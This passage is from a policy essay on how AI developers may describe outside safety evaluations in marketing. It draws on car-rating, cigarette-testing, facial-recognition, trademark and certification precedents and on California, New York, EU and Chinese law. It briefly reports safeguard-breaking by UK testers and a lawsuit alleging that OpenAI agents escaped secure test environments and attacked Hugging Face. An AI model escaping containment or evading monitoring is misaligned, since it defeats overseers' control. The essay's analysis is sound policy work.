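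Under the current version, NHTSA's *Government 5-Star Safety Ratings for Motor Vehicles Advertising and Communication Usage Guidelines*, advertisers should not call a rating "perfect" or use it to call a car "safest". They may not add decimal points, and they should not quote federal employees. If NHTSA has found a safety concern, the advertisement should show it prominently, directly beneath or after the stars. If the maker changes a car partway through a model year, the advertisement should make clear which cars the revised rating covers. The official logo has to appear right beside the rating, so that nobody thinks the government endorses the whole advertisement. These provisions cover most of the ways a developer could make a test look like approval.

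They didn't stop Tesla from repeating the claim. In July 2019, nine months after the letter, Tesla's *Model 3 earns 5-Star Safety Rating from Euro NCAP* (2019) again stated that the car had the lowest probability of injury of any car the US programme had evaluated. The FTC declined to comment on the referral and never announced a case. Morrison's letter became a public embarrassment only because a transparency group obtained it through a records request.

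NHTSA still had an advantage over CAISI. Anyone can look up a car's star rating on NHTSA's website, and the agency can put a "Buyer Alert" next to it. CAISI can't post a correction this way when it doesn't publish its results.

### The cigarette test with the FTC's name

The FTC once lent its name to a misleading cigarette test. In March 1966 it told cigarette makers that they could advertise tar and nicotine measurements from the Cambridge Filter Method if they made no claims about reduced health hazards. In this test, a machine "smoked" each cigarette by taking a two-second, 35-millilitre puff every minute, and technicians measured the tar and nicotine. The National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 7* recounts that the FTC also set up a laboratory to run a modified version, and people came to call the test "the FTC method". In 1987 the FTC closed the laboratory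 and the industry took over the testing, but people kept using the name.

The idea was sensible at the time, because most health officials thought that less tar meant less cancer, and a uniform test would let smokers compare brands. The FTC knew that the machine didn't copy how people smoke. The problem was that smokers of low-tar cigarettes took bigger, deeper or more frequent puffs to get enough nicotine. A smoker who takes 55-millilitre puffs every 30 seconds draws 110 millilitres of smoke a minute, more than three times as much as the machine. Makers could therefore print an accurate figure that had little to do with what the buyer would inhale.

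The FTC was slow to act on this. It asked for an expert review in 1994 and proposed changes to the test in 1997, but then waited for further advice from the health department. In 2001 a national panel found no evidence that four or five decades of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health. The FTC did not propose withdrawing its guidance until July 2008. The Federal Register (2008) notice reports that 27 of the 36 comments supported the withdrawal. The four big American manufacturers opposed it, arguing that smokers would have no standard way to compare brands and that each company might start using its own test.

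The FTC withdrew the guidance effective 26 November 2008 and told advertisers to stop using phrases, such as "per FTC Method", that state or imply that it endorses any machine test. The companies did use the method, so the phrase was accurate, but the FTC objected because readers could take it to mean that the agency vouched for the figures.

In AI, too, a phrase such as "tested with CAISSI's method" could mislead even if the developer followed the method perfectly. A test can also stop being informative once people adapt to it. Attackers will change their jailbreaks, just as smokers changed how they puffed, so a model's score against a fixed list of attacks may be a poor measure of how well its safeguards will hold against people who keep trying. The manufacturers had a point about comparability, though, because if an official body withdraws a flawed common test without replacing it, companies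 are left to choose their own, and their results become harder to compare.

### IntelliVision and a federal test that anyone can read

IntelliVision Technologies sells facial-recognition software that other companies build into products such as home security systems. In December 2024 the FTC accused it of claiming, without adequate evidence, that its software was among the most accurate on the market, had "zero gender or racial bias" and could not be fooled by a photograph. The company had also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*, it used images of about 100,000 people. The Record adds that it made variants of those images for further training.

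The accuracy claims were easy to check because NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, runs a public test of facial-recognition software and IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms. According to the FTC's complaint, the algorithms were not among the hundred best that NIST had tested by December 2023, and their error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth.

IntelliVision paid nothing, but the FTC's final order, from January 2025, forbids the company to misrepresent the accuracy of its software or how it performs for different groups of people. The company must also test its software properly before making such claims again. The order lasts 20 years, according to a law firm's summary, Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025).

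IntelliVision had not claimed that NIST endorsed its software, so the case isn't a precedent on implied approval. But because NIST's test results were public, the FTC could compare the company's claims with them, and so could any customer or competitor. To check a claim about a CAISSI test of a frontier model, the FTC would have to obtain the results from the developer or from another part of the government.

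### The bans in the European Union and Britain

In the EU, a regulator doesn't have to show that a false claim of approval would have affected anyone's decision to buy, because the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 has an annex of practices that are always unfair. One of them is claiming that a product or trader has been "approved, endorsed or authorised by a public or private body" when this is untrue. The same entry covers a company that has an approval but breaks its terms. Another entry bans displaying a quality mark without the necessary authorisation.

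Britain has kept the same ban since leaving the EU. It is now in Schedule 20 to the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer rules took effect in April 2025. The ban refers to both public and private bodies, so it covers false claims of approval by UK AISI, METR or Apollo Research.

This ban deals with "approved by UK AISI" more simply and strongly than American law does. The institute doesn't approve models, so the claim is false, which is more or less enough to decide the case. The ban does very little about "tested by UK AISI", because testing is not approval, endorsement or authorisation, and a company is unlikely to break an absolute ban by using a different word. Even a claim about an invented test, like the one Evolv attributed to a British security body, might fall outside it.

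Regulators would then have to use the general rules on misleading practices, which are closer to the FTC's test. The directive covers false or misleading information about the results and "material features" of tests on a product, as well as statements or symbols that suggest official approval. It applies even to factually correct information if the overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer. But the regulator must show that the deception is likely to change a consumer's decision, which is similar to the FTC's materiality requirement.

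The British penalties are much larger. Without going to court first, the Competition and Markets Authority can decide that a company has broken the rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $2 billion. The FTC would need almost 38,000 violations of its impersonation rule, at $53,088 each, to reach the same sum.

### Limits of these laws

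The EU directive and the British Act protect consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession, but frontier developers earn much of their money from other companies. A ChatGPT subscriber planning a holiday is a consumer, but a bank that buys access to the same model isn't. Separate, older rules on misleading advertising protect businesses in the EU and Britain, but they have no list of banned claims. A false "approved by UK AISI" in a sales presentation to a bank would therefore have to be judged under the ordinary test for misleading advertising.

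This gap is smaller in American law. Evolv's main customers included schools, and IntelliVision sold to other companies. The lighting brochure in the Green Guides is also an industry sales document. But the FTC judges a claim by its audience, and a developer could argue that a bank's technical staff know what an evaluation is. The FTC would also have to find out what the developer had written, since sales presentations and answers to customers' security questionnaires are rarely public.

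Another weakness is that when a misleading claim doesn't break a specific rule, the FTC usually gets an order to stop, and can seek penalties only if the company then breaks the order. A frontier model may be on sale for only a few months before its replacement arrives. The order against IntelliVision became final about six weeks after it was proposed, following an earlier investigation, and Evolv's disputed claims were more than two years old when the FTC sued. A developer that exaggerated a test at launch could therefore make most of its sales of that model before any order arrived. The order would still matter for its next models, because the developer could face penalties for repeating the claim.

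The FTC must also choose to act. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of earlier FTC orders that might burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. But that case was about what customers might do with a tool, and the FTC kept pursuing companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, though it was only 53% accurate in a test. The FTC's chairman by then was Ferguson, who had backed the Evolv settlement as a commissioner.

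A false statement about a test fits this pattern better than the Rytr case does, so the FTC's policy on AI is no reason to rule out a case. The bigger obstacle is the subject matter, because the FTC has announced no case about how a frontier developer described an outside evaluation, and a case about CAISI would require officials to explain in public what the government's own testers did. The administration has kept its testing framework secret and may not want to do that in court. A case about a misleading description of a test by METR or another private tester would be easier to bring, because METR publishes its report and the FTC could compare the description with it.

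## What do AI laws already say about describing outside evaluations?

A state can act on a misleading claim about a frontier model even if the FTC doesn't. California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI that ban misleading statements about its most serious risks and require large developers to disclose some information about their outside testers. The EU requires more testing, but most of the results stay with regulators. China requires companies to register their AI systems, and companies can easily present that registration as approval.

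Two claims are useful for testing each law: "approved by the government" and "evaluated by a government institute before release". The approval claim is false in the United States and Britain, where no authority is responsible for approving models. The evaluation claim is often true, but some readers may take it to mean that the government approved the model.

### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that train a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to "large" developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

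A large developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card. The developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

Under that last requirement, the developer doesn't have to name the evaluators or disclose which version they tested, whether the safeguards were on, who paid or who could veto the findings. A statement such as "Several outside experts contributed to our assessments" might be enough to comply. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 goes well beyond this by naming five testers and reporting that UK AISI broke the safeguards in every round. The duty to report results also covers only assessments that the company conducts under its own published safety framework, so if an outside test isn't part of that framework,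 the developer can probably mention the tester and leave out the findings.

A developer also does not have to use outside testers, though its framework must describe its approach to using them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law has no such requirement.

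The ban on false statements is more useful because it isn't limited to transparency reports or to consumers. A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban should therefore cover a sales presentation to a bank, which the EU and British consumer rules would not cover.

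But "catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The ban would not cover a false claim that an institute had tested a model for racial bias, even if the claim misled buyers.

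The ban also exempts any statement by the developer that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. If its marketing staff sincerely believed that the US government's testing centre had cleared a model, they would still need a reasonable basis for that belief, and the centre's published duties do not include the power to clear models.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Lawmakers reduced it from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a later California State Assembly analysis. For a developer with annual sales of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of sales. The British consumer regulator could fine the same company up to 2,000 times as much. The penalty applies only to large developers, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers smaller ones too.

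Suppose a paragraph on cyberattacks in the launch post for Corvid 2, the invented model, includes the words "approved by the government". This would be a false statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk, and the developer would have difficulty using the good-faith exception. If the same words appeared on a pricing page, the developer could argue they had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

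The claim "Evaluated by a government institute before release" is much harder to challenge because it is true. The Attorney General would have to show that the developer omitted something that made the claim misleading, such as that the testers broke the safeguards within a day. The developer could reply that its system card reported this, but if the card didn't, the state would have a good case.

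A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the full text for five years, so the state might be able to see what the company removed.

SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If an agreement with the federal testing centre forbade any mention of a test, the developer might therefore not have to disclose the test, assuming a court treated the agreement as a contract. The clause would do little to protect a developer that lied about the test, since no sensible agreement would require the developer to lie.

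*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group ARI, warns that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This seems right for claims about outside tests, because an official can recognize "approved by the government" as false without seeing the test results, but needs to know what the evaluator found to see that "evaluated" is misleading.

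### The suit against OpenAI

In November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over what it had told the public about safety. The suit followed a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents running on experimental OpenAI models. Bonta accused the company of having "misled and endangered the public" (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

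The suit relies partly on OpenAI's safety statements. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments they could not break out of. It also alleges that these statements were misleading, that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that the company failed to follow its own policies. No court has ruled on these allegations.

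The title page cites California's unfair-competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant, because a company can break the unfair-competition law by breaking another statute. OpenAI also allegedly ignored its own policies, which resembles a violation of SB 53's requirement that large developers comply with their frameworks.

The case concerns OpenAI's statements about its own testing, not an outside body's, so it would be only an indirect precedent. It could still matter for claims about outside evaluators. A company can argue that a phrase like "robust monitoring" is too vague to be false. If a court rejects that argument, a developer that misdescribes a named institute's test will find it harder to argue the same thing, because its claim is much more specific.

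Bonta also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, even an official with subpoena power may struggle to obtain the test results needed to prove that a true statement is misleading.

### New York's public list

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendments replaced much of the text with language like California's.

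New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is nearly identical to California's law on outside evaluators. It uses the same phrase about the extent of their involvement, the same ban on misleading statements and the same good-faith exception, so the two test sentences would be treated much as they are in California. But in New York a second violation can bring a penalty of up to $3 million, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can consider requiring developers to report or publish more. The office could use this power to require them to name the tester, the version and the main finding without a new statute.

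New York also creates a new way for developers to suggest approval, because the office must publish a list of the companies that have filed a disclosure statement with it. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed this statement and paid a share of the office's costs.

The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but not whether its models are safe. After filing, a company could truthfully write "listed by the New York State Department of Financial Services". That department also licenses banks and insurers, so a corporate customer might well mistake the listing for a licence. The Act has no clause stating that a filing isn't approval, and no specific ban on advertising one. The office could print a notice on the list explaining that filing isn't approval, but this would help only people who looked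 at the list.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, both state laws. SB 53 expressly does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. As of late November 2026, no AI statute had pre-empted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main attempts so far as an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. Members of Congress have also produced bills and drafts. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* summarises a House draft from June, and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported a Senate draft in September.

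| Federal measure | What it does or would do | Likely effect on the state rules about evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Creates a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | None unless a court agrees with a challenge |
| Proposed FTC policy statement, July 2026 | Treats a law like Colorado's AI Act as overridden where it conflicts with a federal scheme | Little by itself, though companies could cite it in court |
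| House draft, June 2026 | Bars states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years | Could suspend much of both laws |
| FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill | Bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting | Aims at exactly these rules, though "new" might spare existing ones |
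| Senate draft, September 2026 | Overrides state AI laws and lets the federal government block unsafe models | Could replace them with a federal system |

The FRONTIER Act would keep state laws that apply to businesses in general, so Bonta's unfair-competition claim could probably go ahead even if the bill overrode the state's AI law. One of the bill's sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, has since proposed that it override only state laws that protect the public less than the bill does. That version would have a better chance in the House, where Democrats take control in January.

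States may also scale back their AI laws before Congress or a court forces them to. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, complained that the new law dropped many of the original's safety and testing requirements.

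The Senate draft would change what a claim about government testing means. If officials had a duty to block unsafe models, "the government tested our model and did not block it" would be more informative than it is now, and developers would have a much stronger reason to advertise it. But officials might still have missed a danger, lacked the time to look or considered only one type of risk. Legislators who create a power to block models should also decide what companies may say about models that officials don't block.

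### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Developers may do this themselves or hire outsiders. They must document the work for the European Commission's AI Office, but the Act doesn't require them to publish the results. It also has no equivalent of California's ban on misleading public statements about catastrophic risk. The Commission can fine a developer for giving it misleading information, but a misleading launch post falls under other laws, such as the EU's general ban on false claims of approval.

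The general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can use to show that they comply, goes further. Signatories promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for the most serious risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. They send the AI Office a report with any available findings from the outside evaluators and publish a summary where this is needed to deal with the risks. The code specifies that a developer does not implicitly endorse an evaluator's report by including it, but has no similar statement that the evaluator does not endorse the model.

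A company signs the code before anyone has checked whether it keeps its promises, and under the code's own terms, following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. "Signatory to the EU code of practice" therefore describes the company's intentions. A signatory may not have signed the whole code. In 2025 xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright.

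A developer could also mislead customers by truthfully saying that its model was "evaluated by the EU". The Commission can test a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts to do so, either because the developer's documents are insufficient to judge compliance or because officials want to investigate a serious risk. Customers would probably take such a test as a mark of quality, even though officials may have ordered it because they were concerned about the model.

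The CE mark, familiar from toys and electrical goods, could be mistaken for outside approval. Under the AI Act, suppliers will put it on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to declare that the systems meet the Act's requirements. After a postponement, these duties start in December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and in August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. For most of the listed uses, the supplier checks the system itself. For some biometric systems, and for products that already need an outside check, an independent body must examine the system first, and its number appears beside the mark.

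"Approved by the EU" would be wrong in both cases, since no EU authority makes the decision. The mark will also go on the finished system, not on the general-purpose model inside it. If a recruitment company gets a CE mark for software that uses Corvid 2, Corvid 2's developer can't treat the mark as a verdict on its model.

### China's filing numbers

In China, a company can often truthfully say that it has registered its AI with the government. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's local guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes three procedures. Companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion file details of those algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Companies that offer large generative models to the public carry out a security assessment and file the model. Companies that build a public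 service on someone else's filed model register that service.

Some of these procedures come much closer to approval than others. A company has ten working days after it starts offering a service to file its algorithm, so the filing can't be permission to launch. For a large model, provincial officials pass the application up to the CAC, which publishes a number once the model has passed. In ordinary speech, it is fair to call such a model "approved by the government," and many news reports used the word "approved" when Baidu and other companies opened their chatbots to the public in August 2023. A company that has only registered a service built on Baidu's model can't claim the same approval for its own work.

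The second test sentence is riskier in China than it looks, because the provider has to carry out the security assessment. A filing number alone therefore doesn't show that a government institute evaluated the model, although officials may have tested it as well.

Filing numbers are also common. The CAC listed 487 newly filed algorithms in a single batch in August 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*. Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file. In *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, an explainer from the law firm Guantao, 王 and 杨 advise companies to read this category broadly, because almost any service that gives information to the public may qualify. A buyer can therefore learn from a filing number that the company has met a common legal duty, but very little about whether its product is better or safer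 than a rival's.

The Cyberspace Administration of China dealt with this problem in March 2019, when it published its first list of registered blockchain services. It said that filing only recorded information and did not mean that it recognised the company or its products, and it forbade anyone to use the filing for commercial purposes. Buyers who see a filing number in an AI company's advertisement should check whether the notice that published the number has the same warning.

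Such a rule would cover both "approved by the CAC" and the true statement "registered with the CAC", and no one would have to prove what readers believed. But customers have good reason to ask whether an AI service is legally on sale, and under a complete ban on commercial use, a company that answered by quoting its filing number could be breaking the rule.

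## Can an evaluator control how its name and findings are used?

The Chinese regulator could forbid companies to advertise their filing numbers because it has power over those companies. METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI have no such power over developers, but they can register a trademark and control who displays it, or test a model only under a contract that limits what the developer may write about the test. Other industries have used both methods for decades, with mixed results.

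### How a certification mark works

A certification mark is a registered sign that its owner lets other companies put on goods or services that meet the owner's standard. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) guide *Certification mark applications* gives the example of a dishwasher with two logos. The LG logo identifies the company that made it, and the Energy Star logo means that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has certified that it meets the agency's energy-efficiency standards.

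To register a certification mark, the owner files a copy of its standards and a statement of which characteristics the mark certifies. The owner also declares that it controls how others use the mark and doesn't make or sell the certified goods.

The owner can lose the mark by breaking these conditions. Under the U.S. Code's *Cancellation of registration*, anyone who expects the mark to harm them can ask for its cancellation at any time if the owner:

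- doesn't control how companies use the mark
- makes or markets the certified goods
- lets companies use the mark for something other than certifying
- discriminates by refusing to certify goods that meet the standard

The FTC can also apply for cancellation on these grounds. According to the law firm Finnegan, the rule against discrimination prevents an owner from using secret or subjective criteria. Courts have mostly rejected claims that an owner lost control of its mark, so an owner that polices its mark imperfectly will probably keep it.

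Today's AI evaluators would struggle to meet these conditions. A certification mark needs a standard, and METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol contains findings but no passing threshold. An evaluator that set a threshold would have to certify every developer that met it, including companies it distrusted. A small nonprofit would also need a fair way to decide whose model to test first. The ban on secret criteria is also a problem, because evaluators have good reason to keep their test questions secret. Publishing the method and the threshold but not the questions might satisfy the ban.

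Obvious names for a certification mark would be hard to register. Heavner and Segers (2025) explain in *Certification Mark Pitfalls* that US law refuses generic words and protects descriptive ones only after consumers associate them with one owner. Swiss and French cheesemakers failed to register "Gruyere" because Americans use the word for a type of cheese. Mexico's tequila regulator defeated a similar challenge, partly with a survey in which 55.4% of respondents believed that tequila comes from Mexico. The trademark board found that "Veterinary Technician Specialist" merely described a job. "Independently Safety Tested" would probably meet the same objection, so any developer could keep using the phrase.

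An evaluator could register a logo containing the words "independently safety tested", as Swiss cheesemakers did with "Le Gruyère", but it would control only the logo. A developer could still write the same words in plain type.

A mark can also certify something narrow. One of the patent office's examples is an onion growers' logo that includes the words "Chemical Residue Tested". An AI evaluator could similarly certify that it ran a published test on a named version and that anyone can read the full report, without judging whether the model is safe. Buyers might still read the mark as approval, and the experiments with the word "breakthrough" are a reason to expect that some would.

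### NIST's mark for encryption products

NIST, which houses the US government's AI testing centre, already owns a certification mark for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. Private laboratories test a module against the FIPS 140-3 standard, and NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security then decide whether to validate it.

NIST's *Use of FIPS 140-3 or FIPS 140-2 Logo and Phrases* sets out how companies may advertise FIPS 140 validation. The seller of a validated module must print "FIPS 140-3 validated" and the module's certificate number next to the logo. A company whose product only contains such a module has to write "FIPS 140-3 Inside" with the number. Buyers can look up the number in NIST's public list to see which module passed.

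These requirements would prevent several of the misleading changes in the Corvid 2 example. A certificate number would tie the claim to one version of the model. If a recruitment company built software on Corvid 2, its customers could see from the word "Inside" that the evaluator had examined the model and not the software. "Validated" is accurate here, unlike in Evolv's press release, because NIST and its Canadian partner judge the module against a published standard.

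NIST also states that the logo implies no endorsement by NIST or by either government. But it requires only the phrase and the number beside the logo, so a buyer may never see that statement. Companies may print the logo on letterhead, where it can seem to cover the whole business, and may keep using it for a "historical" validation, which NIST no longer lists as active. If someone reports a misuse, the programme's staff first ask the company to stop, and pass the case to NIST's lawyers if it refuses.

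Test reports from laboratories accredited through NIST's National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program prohibit customers from using them to claim certification, approval or endorsement by NIST or any federal agency. This rule matters because "tested by a NIST-accredited laboratory" is true, yet it puts NIST's name next to a product that NIST may never have seen.

NIST's regulation on its own calibrations and tests goes further. It bars advertising from referring to NIST's results in a way that implies NIST recommends a product, or with the aim of getting people to buy the product because of those results. The second ban could cover even a true "tested by CAISI" in a launch post. But NIST wrote the regulation for instruments and material samples that customers send in, and it is unclear whether the regulation covers evaluations of AI models under voluntary agreements.

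### The battery additive that nearly cost a director his job

NIST has long been cautious about products. The best-known episode began in the late 1940s, when Jess Ritchie, a businessman from Oakland, California, started selling AD-X2, a powder he said would revive old car batteries. The National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, had tested battery additives for years and found them useless. It reached the same conclusion about AD-X2.

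In December 1952 a Senate committee published test results from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, together with its own consultant's opinion that they supported Ritchie's claims. The MIT researchers had not drawn that conclusion. The seller's allies had added a favourable verdict to a laboratory's measurements, and an AI developer could do the same with an evaluator's findings.

The Post Office barred Ritchie from using the mail in February 1953, relying on the Bureau's tests. The new Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, had the order suspended and then forced out the Bureau's director, Allen Astin. Weeks complained that the Bureau had ignored "the play of the market place", meaning that satisfied customers were evidence too. Hundreds of the Bureau's scientists reportedly threatened to resign, and Weeks gave Astin his job back. Later that year a committee of the National Academy of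 Sciences upheld the Bureau's work.

The dispute helps explain why the agency prefers publishing measurements to commenting on products, and shows that an unfavourable finding can be dangerous for the tester. The AI testing centre is also part of the Commerce Department, and officials have reportedly told it to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Even if the centre had a registered mark, its staff would need their superiors' support to act against an American developer that misused the mark.

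### Energy Star and the gas-powered alarm clock

A mark's credibility also depends on the checks behind it. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested Energy Star by inventing four companies and 20 products. The programme certified 15 of the products, including a gas-powered alarm clock and an "air cleaner" that, in the photograph submitted, was a space heater with a feather duster and strips of flypaper attached. It rejected two, and GAO received no answer on the other three. Real companies also contacted two of the fake firms to buy products because the programme had listed those firms as partners.

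The programme relied largely on manufacturers' own figures until 2011, when the EPA began requiring companies to have products tested in a laboratory it recognised and reviewed by an independent certification body. This fixed the main weakness, but the programme had already spent nearly two decades earning the public's trust.

The same mistake could easily happen with an AI certification mark. METR could explain in its GPT-5.6 Sol report which figures came from OpenAI, but a logo has no room for that explanation. A certifier would also face pressure to approve models quickly, because a developer may finish a model only weeks before launch.

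### Why ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't certify a model

Developers can already get a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, which makes it a tempting source of an official-looking mark. Before issuing one, an auditor checks how the company identifies risks, assigns responsibility and corrects problems. The standard sets no minimum score for any model, so a company could follow its procedures perfectly and still sell a model with weak safeguards, if those procedures allowed it.

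ISO publishes the standard but leaves certification to private bodies. These bodies follow another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which forbids them to let a client put their mark on a product or use it in any way that could suggest the product itself conforms. The client may state on packaging that it has a certified management system, as long as it names the standard and the certification body and doesn't imply that the product is certified.

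Under these rules, a developer may write "Our AI management system is certified under ISO/IEC 42001" and name the certifier, but it may not write "Corvid 2 is ISO-certified". Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025 under a headline about certification "for responsible AI". The text explained that the certificate covers the company's management system, but someone who read only the headline might think an auditor had assessed Claude.

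The certification body has to enforce these rules against its own client. It can demand a correction, or suspend or withdraw the certificate, which are powers METR lacks. But the client pays for the certificate, so a certifier that withdraws it loses a customer.

### Quoting a tester that objects

An evaluator without a mark has much less control. The leading American example is Consumers Union, the nonprofit that published the magazine Consumer Reports. It took no advertising and didn't want companies to use its ratings in their ads. As early as 1960 it was seeking an injunction against the appliance maker Admiral. Judge Cashin (1960), in *Consumers Union of United States, Inc. v. Admiral Corporation*, noted that Consumers Union rated products and called some of them a "Best Buy".

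In 1983 Consumer Reports reviewed lightweight vacuum cleaners, and General Signal, which made the Regina brand, quoted the review in two television commercials. Consumers Union sued. A federal judge ordered the company to stop broadcasting the commercials while the case continued, on the ground that they infringed the magazine's copyright.

The appeals court cancelled that order. Judge Timbers, who wrote the opinion, saw the case as a question of how copyright's fair use exception fits with the Constitution's protection of advertising. The commercials had copied 29 words from an article of about 2,100 and didn't compete with the magazine for readers. Consumers Union's trademark claim didn't justify the order either. The ruling concerned only the temporary ban, and one judge dissented when the court refused to rehear the case. Still, the ruling left Consumers Union without a quick way to get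 the commercials off the air.

The commercials also displayed a disclaimer that Consumer Reports did not endorse Regina's products. The disclaimer makes Regina look more honest and strengthened its legal position, but it may not have helped viewers much if they treated it the way shoppers treat the notice on supplements.

An AI evaluator's report would probably get no more protection than the magazine's review. Copyright covers the wording of METR's report but not the facts in it, so a developer could describe the findings in its own words.

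Trademark law gives an evaluator some control over its name, but a doctrine called nominative fair use lets others use the name to refer to the evaluator under certain conditions. A federal appeals court in California set out these conditions in 1992, when it ruled for two newspapers that the pop group New Kids on the Block had sued for using its name in paid telephone polls about the group. The name must be necessary to identify its owner, the user may take no more of the mark than necessary, and nothing may suggest the owner's sponsorship or endorsement.

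"METR tested Corvid 2 in June" seems to meet the three conditions. There is no practical way to identify METR without its name, and the sentence uses no logo and doesn't claim that METR liked the model. If the sentence appeared under the heading "Safe for your business" and next to METR's logo, the developer would have trouble meeting the second and third conditions. METR could then ask a court to stop the advertisement, though METR would need evidence that it was likely to mislead readers.

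Courts don't all apply the doctrine in the same way. The New York appeals court treats the three conditions as considerations to weigh, not as a complete defence. It applied the doctrine in a 2016 dispute about CISSP, a certification mark showing that a computer security professional has passed an examination and met other requirements. A training company had advertised its instructor as a "Master CISSP". The lower court ruled for the company, but the appeals court sent the case back, explaining that confusion about certification counts as well as confusion about who made a product. A registered mark would therefore help an AI evaluator against a developer that implied a higher status than its model had earned, but it wouldn't let the evaluator veto every mention of its name.

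The evaluator could also sue for false advertising, which doesn't require a registered mark. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that a plaintiff must show harm to a commercial interest in reputation or sales. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. This makes its findings more credible but could make commercial harm harder to prove.

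### What a contract can require

A contract avoids many of these difficulties because the developer accepts the limits before it gets the test. The evaluator has bargaining power because developers want to use outside testers' names. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or build confidence in them. A developer that couldn't mention the assessment would lose part of that benefit.

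The American Dental Association used this kind of leverage with Crest toothpaste. In August 1960 it authorised Procter & Gamble to advertise a specific statement that Crest had "been shown to be an effective anticaries dentifrice", meaning a toothpaste that prevents decay, and could be of significant value alongside conscientious oral hygiene and regular professional care. Within about two years Crest became the best-selling toothpaste in the United States.

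The approved wording kept the evidence and its limits in the same sentence, so Procter & Gamble couldn't truthfully quote the Association as promising healthy teeth to every buyer. But the Association did recommend the product, and its name probably influenced buyers more than the qualifications did. An AI evaluator that doesn't want to recommend a model would need wording that also makes this clear, such as "METR tested this version for two abilities and does not judge whether it is safe to release".

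An evaluator could ask for other terms as well. The table applies the main ones to the developer of Corvid 2.

| Contract term | What the developer would have to accept | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approved wording | It may describe the test only in a sentence that the evaluator has agreed to, wherever the description appears | Journalists, investors and companies that resell the model never signed the contract |
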